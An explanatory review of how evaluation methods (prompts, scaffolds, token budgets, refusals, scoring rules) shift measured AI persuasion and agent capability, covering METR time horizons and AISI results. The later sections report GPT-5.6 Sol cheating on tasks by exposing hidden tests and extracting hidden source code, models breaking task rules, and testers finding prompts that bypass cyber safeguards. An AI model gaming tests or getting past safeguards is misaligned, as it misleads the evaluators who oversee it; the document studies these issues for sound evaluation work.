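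It isn't clear why the information prompt made GPT-5 less persuasive. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 often urged participants to do something, such as sign a petition or call a representative. Chen and colleagues found that conversations with more of these appeals shifted opinion more, while citing sources and numbers had no clear association with persuasion. That fits poorly with the idea that persuasion depends on the number of claims. However, these are correlations, and a model may urge action mainly when someone is already changing their mind.

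### Letting the AI write fast and at length

The format of a test can limit a model's performance as much as a poor prompt can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* randomly matched each participant with an AI system or a human persuader, without telling them which it was. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

The toughest opponents were 56 competitive debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI systems beat them by 4.6 points when the researchers pooled their first three studies, and by 6.0 points in the study that included the debaters.

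The debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI systems replied with about 294 words in under a second. In the next study, the researchers made some of the AI systems write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5), or about 30%.

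The study changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. Length seems the more likely explanation, because the ratings that dropped most when the AI was restricted were for the strength of its arguments and how much participants had learned.

A test with short messages would therefore understate what a model could do in a long private chat, but not necessarily what it could do on a platform where people only read short posts. Persuasive ability depends on the conditions, as autonomous ability does, so any definition of "well equipped" has to specify how much the model is allowed to write.

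These experiments included models from several generations, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, the strongest persuaders were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, followed by models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. But in the attitude studies, every model had an information prompt. If that prompt hurts GPT-5.4's performance as much as it hurt GPT-5's, that may partly explain why GPT-5.4 ranked below the Claude models. The ranking also doesn't show how much more persuasive models became from one generation to the next.

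### How uneven post-training can hide a trend

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether training models with more computing power makes them more persuasive, using models whose training compute varied by a factor of more than 10,000. If it does, models should keep getting more persuasive as long as developers keep increasing training compute.

A set of open models all received the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary chat conversations unrelated to persuasion. Among these models, the persuasive effect grew by 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in training compute (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25).

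They also tested models that developers had post-trained themselves, such as GPT-4o and Grok-3. Among these, the effect grew by only 0.32 points per tenfold increase, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. They therefore found no reliable growth, but they can't rule it out, since the interval just includes the 1.83 points seen in the open models. A direct comparison suggests that the two growth rates differ by 1.39 points, though the interval for that difference, 0.11 to 2.72, only narrowly excludes zero.

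A simple equation shows how growth could be present in the second group but hard to see:

E = k + b · log₁₀(C) + q

E is the persuasive effect, C is the training compute, b is the growth in the effect per tenfold increase in compute, and k is a constant. The last term, q, is the amount post-training adds to or subtracts from the effect. All the open models have the same q, so any rise in E among them comes from compute, but q varies among the developers' models by an amount that nobody outside the companies knows.

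Four models from the third study show the problem. The compute figures are outside estimates, and all four models appear without persuasion post-training:

| Model | Training compute relative to GPT-4o | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 1 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 1 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 5.5 | 10.51 |
| Grok-3 beta | About 12 | 9.05 |

A test of only two models can suggest that persuasion rises or falls with compute, depending on the pair. GPT-4.5 scores 1.9 points higher than the August GPT-4o, a smaller model, but Grok-3 scores 2.7 points lower than the March GPT-4o despite using more compute.

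If b is 1.83 points per tenfold increase in training compute, Grok-3's extra compute should add about 2 points. The two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.50 points across all the study's conditions, including those with the reward model, though they have no known difference in compute. At the open models' growth rate, a gap that large would require about 80 times as much training compute.

If q is unrelated to compute, uneven post-training makes the estimate of b less precise but no more likely to be too low than too high. The estimate will tend to be too low only if models with more compute also tend to get post-training that makes them less persuasive. The estimate of 0.32 is compatible with either possibility. Random errors in the compute figures could also have pulled it towards zero, because such errors flatten a fitted line.

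It's also possible that the growth really does slow down. A curved line didn't fit the open models reliably better than a straight one, but the largest of them, Llama 3.1 405B, used about as much training compute as GPT-4o. We can't tell from that fit what happens at five or ten times that amount, the range of GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other work that suggests diminishing returns from larger models.

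### Why this doesn't show that safety training is to blame

These experiments don't show that safety training is what keeps the developers' models from becoming more persuasive. Post-training covers everything a developer does after the first stage of training, including making a model more helpful, changing its tone and teaching it to write at greater length. Hackenburg and colleagues knew that the two versions of GPT-4o had different post-training, but OpenAI hadn't told them what the differences were.

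The limited evidence points more towards writing style. The March 2025 version was more persuasive than the August version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. Among the developers' models, the number of checkable claims per conversation could account for about 75% of the explainable variation in persuasive effect. A developer could change the number of claims without considering safety.

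The 3.50 points can also be compared with a direct test of GPT-4o. Costello and colleagues compared the standard model with a version whose safeguards had been removed and found a difference of about 1.7 points, though the true difference could be zero. The test was on conspiracy theories, where safeguards should matter more than on ordinary politics.

Safety training could still have an effect that these studies would miss. For example, it might teach a model to hedge, and Chen and colleagues found that conversations with more hedging shifted opinion less. But they didn't test where the hedging came from. To separate the effect of safety training from that of the rest of post-training, a developer would have to train two copies of one model identically except for safety training, then have both argue about ordinary political issues.

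### How much room is left on the scale?

Ratings can't go above 100, and this cap reduces the measured effect of strong persuaders more than that of weak ones, which makes progress look slower than it is. Suppose that without the cap, one model would raise everyone's rating by 15 points and a better one would raise it by 30. People who start at 80 would reach 95 with the first model but only 100 with the second, so the measured improvement would be 5 points instead of 15.

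In the contest between AI systems and humans, the AI systems led by 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, but by only 3.7 points among those at the 75th. The researchers think the lead may have been smaller partly because people who already agreed had less room to change.

Testers can avoid most of the problem. For the first part of their research, Hackenburg and colleagues chose issues with moderate public support. In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues had the model argue against each participant's existing view, which gave everyone room to move. But their main measure records only whether someone supports the model's side, so it misses a shift from strong to mild opposition.

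The ceiling probably isn't the main reason the developers' models showed no reliable growth. People who disagree with a statement start in the lower half of the scale, so they have at least 50 points of room to move up. Even the most persuasive combinations moved them by only 26.1 points on average.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite psychological theories on which nobody can be persuaded beyond a certain point, however good the argument, and people may reach that point before the top of the scale. If that's right, some of the slowdown would be real rather than caused by a flaw in the test. The elicitation gap would also be smaller, because a better-equipped model couldn't persuade people any further once they had reached their limit.

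### Which methods remain untested?

The two Hackenburg studies leave out several things a determined persuader might use. Neither reports a comparison in which the persuading model could search the web. Search might help a lot if models run short of reliable facts.

The experiments also don't compare short reasoning with long reasoning. Many newer models can reason at length before answering, and a model might use that time to plan a conversation or anticipate objections. The AI systems that beat the debaters replied in under a second, which leaves little time for searching or planning. The closest these experiments come to using extra inference compute is having the reward model choose from a batch of 12 or 20 replies, which is a narrow use of it.

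Hackenburg and colleagues also used the reward model only to choose among replies the persuading model had written. They didn't use it to train that model through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and gets rewarded for doing it well. Developers have used reinforcement learning to improve their models' mathematics and programming. Training a model with a reward based on real changes in opinion might increase its persuasiveness more than choosing among its replies does.

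Repeated contact could matter most outside the laboratory. Among people who answered a follow-up survey after a median of 10 months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Those participants had one conversation per issue in each study, typically lasting about 14 minutes. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day could hear the same case many times, and the researchers leave to future work whether that would sustain or increase the effect. They also leave to future work the effects of speech and video, which could favour either AI or human persuaders.

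These methods could make the elicitation gap considerably larger than the roughly 4 points implied by Hackenburg and colleagues' results. But they might not, since imitation training did almost nothing and deep canvassing made models less persuasive. The 4 points also come from models available in May 2025, and GPT-5's reaction to the information prompt suggests that methods developed on one generation of models can stop working on the next.

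## How much do scaffolds, tools and compute raise agent scores?

A better scaffold can almost double a model's score or barely raise it. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the bugs in a well-known set of programming problems with a simple scaffold, and 62% with the best public one. But when METR moved its tests to a different software platform, which also changed the scaffolds, its time horizon estimates changed by much less than their margins of error.

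Many people use METR's time-horizon series to judge how fast AI autonomy is growing, so it matters whether elicitation gaps distort its trend. If every model's true horizon is twice its measured one, all the models look weaker than they are, but the measured growth rate is right. If that ratio changes between generations of models, the measured growth rate is wrong too.

### METR's series and its revisions

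Kwa and colleagues first published the series in March 2025 and later extended it to OpenAI's o3. The 50% time horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for o3. It doubled every 207 days on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

In January 2026, METR released a second version, Time Horizon 1.1. It raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. It also moved its tests from Vivaria, a platform METR had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source platform from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The table shows how some of the estimates changed, in minutes:

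| Model | Release | First version | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4, updated | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 |

The models themselves hadn't changed, but the older ones now looked weaker and the newer ones stronger, so the trend became steeper. METR's doubling times, in days, depend on both the version and the starting year:

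| Models included | First version | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

A doubling time of 109 days means that the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. At 89 days it grows about seventeenfold.

METR attributes the changes in individual estimates mostly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which would also change the trend. Nguyen and Fithian reproduced METR's chart from its public data, so outsiders can check the calculation. But reproducing the chart can't show whether METR got each model to perform as well as it could.

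METR corrected the series in March 2026, lowering recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the January figures for those models are somewhat high. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

### How hard METR tries with each model

Kwa and colleagues put far more work into o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet than into the other models. Ten of the twelve models whose scaffolds they list used a basic one, in which the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches its limit. o1 seemed to struggle with tools and responding to feedback, so METR gave it a more elaborate scaffold. At each step, o1 wrote a plan, three possible commands that followed it and three that ignored it. It then rated each command twice, and the scaffold ran the one with the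 highest average rating.

METR develops its scaffolds on separate tasks and doesn't tailor them to the tasks in the main test. This makes models easier to compare, but someone who wanted an agent to do one particular job would tailor the scaffold to it and probably get better results from the same model.

Kwa and colleagues also found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what an engineer would have cost at about $144 an hour. Testers could therefore spend ten times as much on most of these runs and still pay less than they would for an engineer.

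Raising the token limit alone probably wouldn't have raised scores much, because success rates levelled off well below the limit for most of the models whose costs Kwa and colleagues recorded. To benefit from a larger budget, those models would probably have needed to work differently, for example by making several attempts and keeping the best one. The cost data doesn't include the newest models in the paper, o3 and o4-mini, which may have had more to gain.

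When METR changes its procedure, it re-runs only some older models. In January 2026 it re-estimated 14 of 33 models. It left out models that companies had withdrawn, models that were far behind the leaders when they came out, and models such as GPT-3 that would have needed major changes to the scaffold. The 196-day doubling time in the new version therefore still relies on the original estimates for models released before 2023. METR's account of the revision doesn't mention a new search for the best scaffold for each older model.

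METR did check how much difference the new platform made. It ran five models on the original tasks with both platforms and got these horizons, in minutes:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria than with Inspect when METR compared their scores task by task. The differences almost disappeared on the new tasks, where o3's time horizon was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect. So METR's results don't seem very sensitive to switching between two reasonable general-purpose set-ups. The comparison can't show how much a scaffold designed to get the most out of one model would raise that model's scores.

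METR has also measured time horizons with Claude Code and Codex, coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites that work among studies that found little or no benefit from extra inference compute. So using a company's own coding agent may not be enough to reveal a large elicitation gap.

### The same model with two set-ups

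Much larger gaps appear when testers compare a simple scaffold with the best known one. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software. Their simple scaffold gave the model tools for running commands and editing files, with a limit of 50 messages and two million tokens per attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the bugs with this scaffold, while the best scaffold on the public leaderboard known to use the same model had reached 62.2%.

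The best scaffolds usually let a model use more compute. Many also have separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again. Some of the extra 29 points may therefore come from knowledge of how SWE-bench works, which wouldn't help an agent much with other kinds of work.

OpenAI's o3-mini system card reports that the model scored 39% on the same test with a public scaffold called Agentless and 61% with OpenAI's internal tools. The two scores came from slightly different versions of o3-mini, so the tools may not explain the whole gap.

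Pimpale and colleagues also forecast agents' future scores. They first predicted future models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. They then used the past relationship between Arena ratings and test scores to predict agents' success rates. For January 2026, they forecast 54% on SWE-bench Verified with simple scaffolds and 87% with the best ones.

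They forecast a smaller difference on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where agents would score 55% with simple scaffolds and 66% with the best ones. They think this was probably because people had put far less effort into getting high scores on Cybench. The same may be true of persuasion, where only a few teams have tried to get the most out of a model.

### A controlled comparison of scaffolds

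A simple scaffold and the leader on a public leaderboard differ in many ways at once, and the leaderboard shows only the best of many attempts. In a more controlled test, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), the independent researcher Starace gave five models three attempts at each of 139 questions with each of three scaffolds. GAIA tests general-purpose assistants on questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning.

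One scaffold was ReAct, the standard loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. Another made the model write a full plan before using any tools. The most elaborate divided the work among a planner, an actor that carried out each step, and a rater that reviewed progress.

On the easier questions, the gap between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds ranged from 4 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 23 for Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. On the harder questions, it ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.5 to 20 for Haiku.

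A software fault interrupted many runs, especially for Claude models with the two more structured scaffolds, and these figures count the interrupted runs as failures. When Starace excluded those runs, the gap on the harder questions rose from 14 points to 28 for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's most capable model in the test, and from 10 points to 22 for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results didn't support this. With the interrupted runs excluded, Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds on the harder questions than the smaller Claude models did. The planner, actor and rater scaffold beat ReAct for Claude models on those questions, but not for GPT-5.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. As with the information prompt in the persuasion experiments, a method that helps one company's models may not help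 another's.

A better scaffold doesn't always cost more. Gemini was most accurate on the harder questions when it planned first, and this was also the cheapest of the fifteen combinations of model and scaffold.

The 28-point gap may overstate the effect of scaffolding. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so some of the gap may come from the tools. The gap is also the best of three results minus the worst, so random variation alone would produce one. Starace turned off the models' extended reasoning to save money, so all the scores could understate what the models can do.

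### Scores as curves over compute

An agent can also do better with the same scaffold if it has more inference compute. AISI's *More compute, more capability* therefore treats a model's capability as a curve that shows how often it succeeds at each budget. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, calculate the curve like this:

S(t) = (1/N) · Σ sᵢ · 1(kᵢ ≤ t)

N is the number of runs. For most tests, sᵢ is 1 if run i produces a correct answer and 0 if it doesn't, and kᵢ is the number of tokens the run had used when it first produced one. The last term is 1 if kᵢ is no larger than the budget t, and 0 otherwise. If three of five runs succeed, after 0.5 million, 3 million and 12 million tokens, the score is 20% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% at 10 million and 60% at 20 million.

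If the curve has flattened by the end of the test, more tokens won't help much with that scaffold, though another scaffold might.

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, dating from May 2025 to March 2026. All six used the same simple scaffold and had the same large token budgets. When a run became too long for a model to take in, the scaffold had the model summarise the earlier part and continue. Models could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other half they said only that they had saved the answer.

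The table shows how much the average score rose from a typical published budget to the largest budget tested. Where published budgets vary, the starting point is the highest of them.

| Test | Typical budget, tokens | Largest budget, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
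| TerminalBench (command-line jobs) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software tests rose little, partly because testers already run them with large token budgets. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance across those two tests by about 25%. A test with 1 million tokens would therefore miss a substantial part of software agents' ability, much more than a test with 16 million would. The FrontierMath result is less certain because it rests on only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

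These curves also reflect some help that models wouldn't always have in practice. A run counts as a success if any of its answers is right, even if the model didn't know which one. In the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the tests when McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. A coding agent can often check its own answer by running the code, but someone asking an open-ended question usually has no such check.

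HealthBench shows that how a model uses its tokens can matter more than how many it uses. A larger token budget added almost nothing to a single long run. But when the researchers split the same total budget into ten separate runs and counted only the best, the share of conversations that passed their threshold rose from 50% to 78%. Getting that benefit in real use would require a reliable way to pick the best answer. Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to pick persuasive replies.

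AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its work and recover from mistakes, and may help less when feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. An AI trying to persuade someone gets only noisy feedback during the conversation, so extra compute could help it less, but none of these tests included persuasion.

### Small budgets hide the longest tasks

A low token limit lowers an agent's scores most on long tasks. Using its own cybersecurity tasks and METR's software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each task with the time the task takes a skilled person. It found that the tokens needed rise roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long requires roughly five to ten times as many tokens.

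AISI's simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks only when the budget was at least 10 million tokens.

Time horizons are especially sensitive to the token budget because they depend on how success falls as tasks get longer. AISI estimated frontier models' 80% horizon on its cybersecurity tasks, meaning the length of task they complete 80% of the time. It was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

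AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon on these tasks doubled every 4.7 months when agents had 2.5 million tokens. At that rate, going from 2 hours to 14 would take about 13 months. So a tester who kept the smaller budget could underestimate frontier agents by more than a year of progress, compared with testing them at the larger budget.

This fits Pimpale and colleagues' explanation for the small gap on Cybench. The tasks and models are different, but cybersecurity agents performed much better when given longer runs.

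### Do newer models gain more from extra compute?

AISI found that a larger token budget steepened the growth trend in the 80% horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, on its cybersecurity tasks. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every four months at the smaller budget, it would double every two and a half months at the larger one.

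The pattern is less consistent elsewhere. McFadyen and colleagues measured how quickly each model's success rate rose with extra tokens once it had started solving tasks. They then compared this with release dates using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every newer model has a steeper curve than every older one, −1 if the order is exactly reversed, and 0 if there is no overall pattern:

| Test | Kendall's tau |
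|---|---|
| AISI's cybersecurity tasks | 0.94 |
| FrontierMath | 0.60 |
| TerminalBench | 0.60 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.20 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.07 |
| HealthBench | −0.07 |

The cybersecurity result covers ten models and is very clear. The FrontierMath and TerminalBench results cover only six. With six models, chance alone would produce a tau of 0.60 or higher about one time in fifteen, so these two results are suggestive at best.

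Splitting the compute budget into ten separate runs also tended to help newer models less than older ones on all five main tests. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. Older models seem to benefit from starting over, while newer ones can keep making progress in a single long run. A tester who tries only separate runs could therefore conclude that elicitation matters less as models improve, when newer models need longer runs.

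### What a higher score means for the trend

Suppose a model released this year scores much higher than last year's, but testers have also improved their scaffolds and raised their budgets. Some of the increase may come from better testing, if earlier tests understated what last year's model could do too. Or the new model may be able to use the extra tools and tokens in ways the old one can't.

The difference matters because the two possibilities bias the trend in opposite directions. For time horizons, a convenient way to write the relationship is:

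log₂(M) = log₂(L) − g

M is the measured horizon, L is the latent horizon at a stated budget, and g is the number of doublings that the test misses. The measured trend equals the latent trend only if g stays constant.

Better elicitation can make progress look faster than it is. For example, an older model might have a latent horizon of one hour but a measured horizon of only 30 minutes because its scaffold is poor. If the next model has a latent horizon of two hours and a better scaffold brings out all of it, the measured horizon doubles twice, from 30 minutes to two hours, although ability has doubled only once.

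Now suppose the test measures the older model's full one-hour ability. The newer model could manage four hours with a large token budget, but the testers keep the old token limit and measure two. Ability has doubled twice but the chart shows one doubling, so progress looks slower than it was.

A changing gap can affect forecasts much more than a constant one. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and assumes a doubling time of 218 days. AI agents would then reach a one-month horizon, about 167 working hours, 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, they would reach it only about 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long, they would reach it 4.8 years later.

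There is evidence that comparisons between older and newer models can either overstate or understate progress. Better scaffolds can later raise an older model's score a lot, as they did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A chart that put its 33% next to a newer model's 62% with a better scaffold would make the newer model look 29 points better, although the older one could nearly have matched it with a better scaffold. In AISI's cybersecurity results, a budget of 2.5 million tokens holds newer models back more than older ones, which understates progress.

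It's less clear which problem is bigger in METR's series. METR gave o1 a special scaffold and several weeks of attention, while most of the GPT-4 models got the basic loop, which may have made progress from the GPT-4 models to o1 look too fast. The change of platform from Vivaria to Inspect could also have affected the trend. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about 5 doublings above GPT-4o's with Vivaria and 5.5 with Inspect, but the error bars on both horizons are wide enough that the half-doubling difference could easily be chance.

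AISI's 60% figure probably shouldn't be applied to METR's trend. The figure comes from comparing a small budget with one twenty times larger, whereas Kwa and colleagues gave most of their models enough tokens for success rates to level off. Scores on the software tests in McFadyen and colleagues' experiment also rose little beyond the largest budgets that testers already use. METR's horizons for newer models could still be too low if those models can benefit from much longer runs or better scaffolds, but the published comparisons don't show by how much.

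The most direct way to separate the two explanations is to run both the old and new models with both the old and new procedures. If the new procedure raises both models' horizons by the same proportion, the old test understated both horizons but got the growth rate right. If it raises the new model's horizon by a larger proportion, the old test also made progress look too slow. Testers would need to try a range of budgets and scaffolds, because a procedure that suits only the new model could make the old one look worse than it is.

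Outside testers can retest an old model with a better scaffold only while the model is still available. METR ran an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks with the old Vivaria platform before OpenAI withdrew both models. Outside testers can no longer find out what those two models would have scored with a better scaffold.

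## Do refusals, cheating and test ceilings distort agent scores too?

Safety training can lower a model's score on agent tasks as much as on persuasion tests. On one web-based task, the helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3-mini succeeded in 92% of attempts and the safety-trained version in none. But METR's tasks are mostly ordinary technical work, which is unlikely to trigger refusals. Cheating and a shortage of long tasks probably distort METR's time-horizon estimates more than refusals do.

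### Refusals on sensitive work

The o3-mini result comes from a test in which OpenAI gave models a browser and asked them to do a lab assistant's tasks, such as ordering synthetic DNA from a supplier. On the DNA-ordering task, the helpful-only version scored 92% and the safety-trained version scored 0%. OpenAI doesn't explain the drop, but refusal is the most likely cause. Both versions scored 92% when they had to find a published virus sequence online, so safety training hadn't made o3-mini worse at using a browser.

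OpenAI reports only ten attempts per task, but ten attempts can't produce a rate of 92% (11 out of 12 would). The safety-trained o1-mini also completed the same order every time, so this kind of training doesn't block the task in every model.

Without the browser, both versions of o3-mini scored 0% on the order, so a tester using that weaker set-up would have concluded that safety training made no difference. Refusing doesn't lower a model's score on a task it would have failed anyway, so refusals could lower agent scores more as scaffolds and models improve.

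Developers also use classifiers, separate programs that watch a conversation and block dangerous output. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that with blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, scored 83.6% on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking on, the model solved 10% of the tasks when OpenAI used the best all-purpose attack its automated search had found, and 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. An outside tester could therefore record almost no ability in an agent that can do more than four-fifths of the tasks.

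A determined attacker might still reach that ability. In every round of its testing, AISI found prompts that got past the cyber safeguards for many kinds of request, often within hours. The model also seemed to keep its skill on public hacking tests. OpenAI worked to block the prompts AISI reported, but AISI expects to find similar ones.

Safeguards can also change which model ranks first. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tests agents in eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second with 10.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6%. The testers' firm, SemiAnalysis, thinks safety filters held back both Opus and Astra. Without the cybersecurity, biology and alignment tasks, where the filters were active, Astra came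 first. But Astra may simply have been bad at some of those tasks, so the new ranking doesn't measure the effect of the filters.

A tester can sometimes set bounds on how much refusals lower a score. On a quiz about hands-on biology, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 scored 65% when refusals and partial answers counted as wrong, and 83.8% when they all counted as right. If it had done as well on those questions as on the rest, it would have scored about 80%. OpenAI uses an expert score of about 80% as a warning level, so whether GPT-5.4 reaches it depends on how refusals are counted.

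### How much of METR's suite do refusals affect?

Safeguards are most likely to interfere with the cybersecurity tasks in METR's suite. METR doesn't publish a count of refusals, but its testers would probably notice frequent ones during elicitation.

The curve METR fits gives a rough idea of how much refusals would matter. If a model refuses a share r of tasks at every length, its chance of success on a task of length t becomes:

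p = (1 − r) · σ(β · (log h − log t))

With β set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, refusing 10% of tasks lowers the point where the curve crosses 50% by about 14%, and refusing 20% lowers it by about 30%. At the 89-day doubling time METR estimated for models since 2024, the first loss equals about three weeks of progress and the second about six and a half weeks. The loss would be larger if the model refused mostly long tasks, because a strong model's horizon depends heavily on those.

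OpenAI gave METR both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without safeguards. Comparing the two may directly measure how much refusals lower scores on METR's tasks, but METR (2026) doesn't report separate scores for them.

A developer's caution can also lower scores without causing refusals. *How to game the METR plot* speculates that low accuracy on tasks of two to four hours may reflect Anthropic's reluctance to train its models on cybersecurity. If so, removing the models' refusals wouldn't give them the missing skill.

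### Three horizons for one model

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's trial submissions included code that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

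A run like that doesn't show whether the model could have done the work honestly. METR normally counts it as a failure, but it also calculated the 50% horizon under two other rules:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

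Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks, which is about 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or more than a year of progress at the 89-day rate.

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It judged that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors, based on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-run trend. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

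If METR caught all the cheating, the horizon GPT-5.6 Sol would have reached by working honestly should lie between the lowest estimate, which counts every cheating run as a failure, and the highest, which counts them all as successes. METR usually counts cheating runs as failures, which can create an elicitation gap. METR thinks the scaffold's prompts and the tasks' wording affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might turn some cheating runs into honest successes.

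OpenAI suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol cheats partly because its training made it more persistent. If newer models are generally more persistent, METR's rule could lower their scores more than older models' scores and make progress look slower than it is. But the evidence for a steady rise in cheating is mixed. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Tamindir reports that models broke at least one task rule in 196 of 200 cybersecurity attempts in GDPx's alignment tests.

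Inventing evidence is the closest equivalent to cheating in persuasion. METR gives a model no credit when it succeeds by cheating, while Hackenburg et al. and Costello et al. give full credit when a false claim convinces a participant.

### Why the scoring rule matters so much

A strong agent passes nearly all the short tasks whatever the rule, so its horizon depends on a small number of long ones. Suppose a test has only one-hour and 16-hour tasks. An agent passes 95% of the one-hour tasks. On the 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in 45% of runs, cheats in 30% and fails in 25%. Drawing METR's type of curve through the two success rates gives these horizons:

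| Treatment of cheating runs | Success on 16-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 45% | 13 hours |
| Leave out | 64% | 32 hours |
| Count as successes | 75% | 83 hours |

The rule changes the success rate by 30 percentage points but makes the horizon about six times as long. If the agent passes fewer than half the 16-hour tasks, the curve crosses 50% between the two lengths tested. If it passes 75%, the curve doesn't reach 50% until well beyond the longest task, partly because it falls more slowly.

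Leaving out the cheating runs can distort the score because those runs aren't a random sample. For GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. That helps explain why the upper end of the confidence interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

### Running out of long tasks

Even an agent that never cheats can be too capable for the test to measure accurately. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite it introduced in January 2026, so it lists Claude Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least" 16 hours. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the other 26.

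In a note on the limits of its method, METR writes that the error bars on its time horizons used to be a factor of about two in each direction and have widened as models approach the top of its task suite. If the longest tasks take people half as long as METR estimates, the chart exaggerates recent progress, because the newest models' horizons are too high while GPT-4's is about right.

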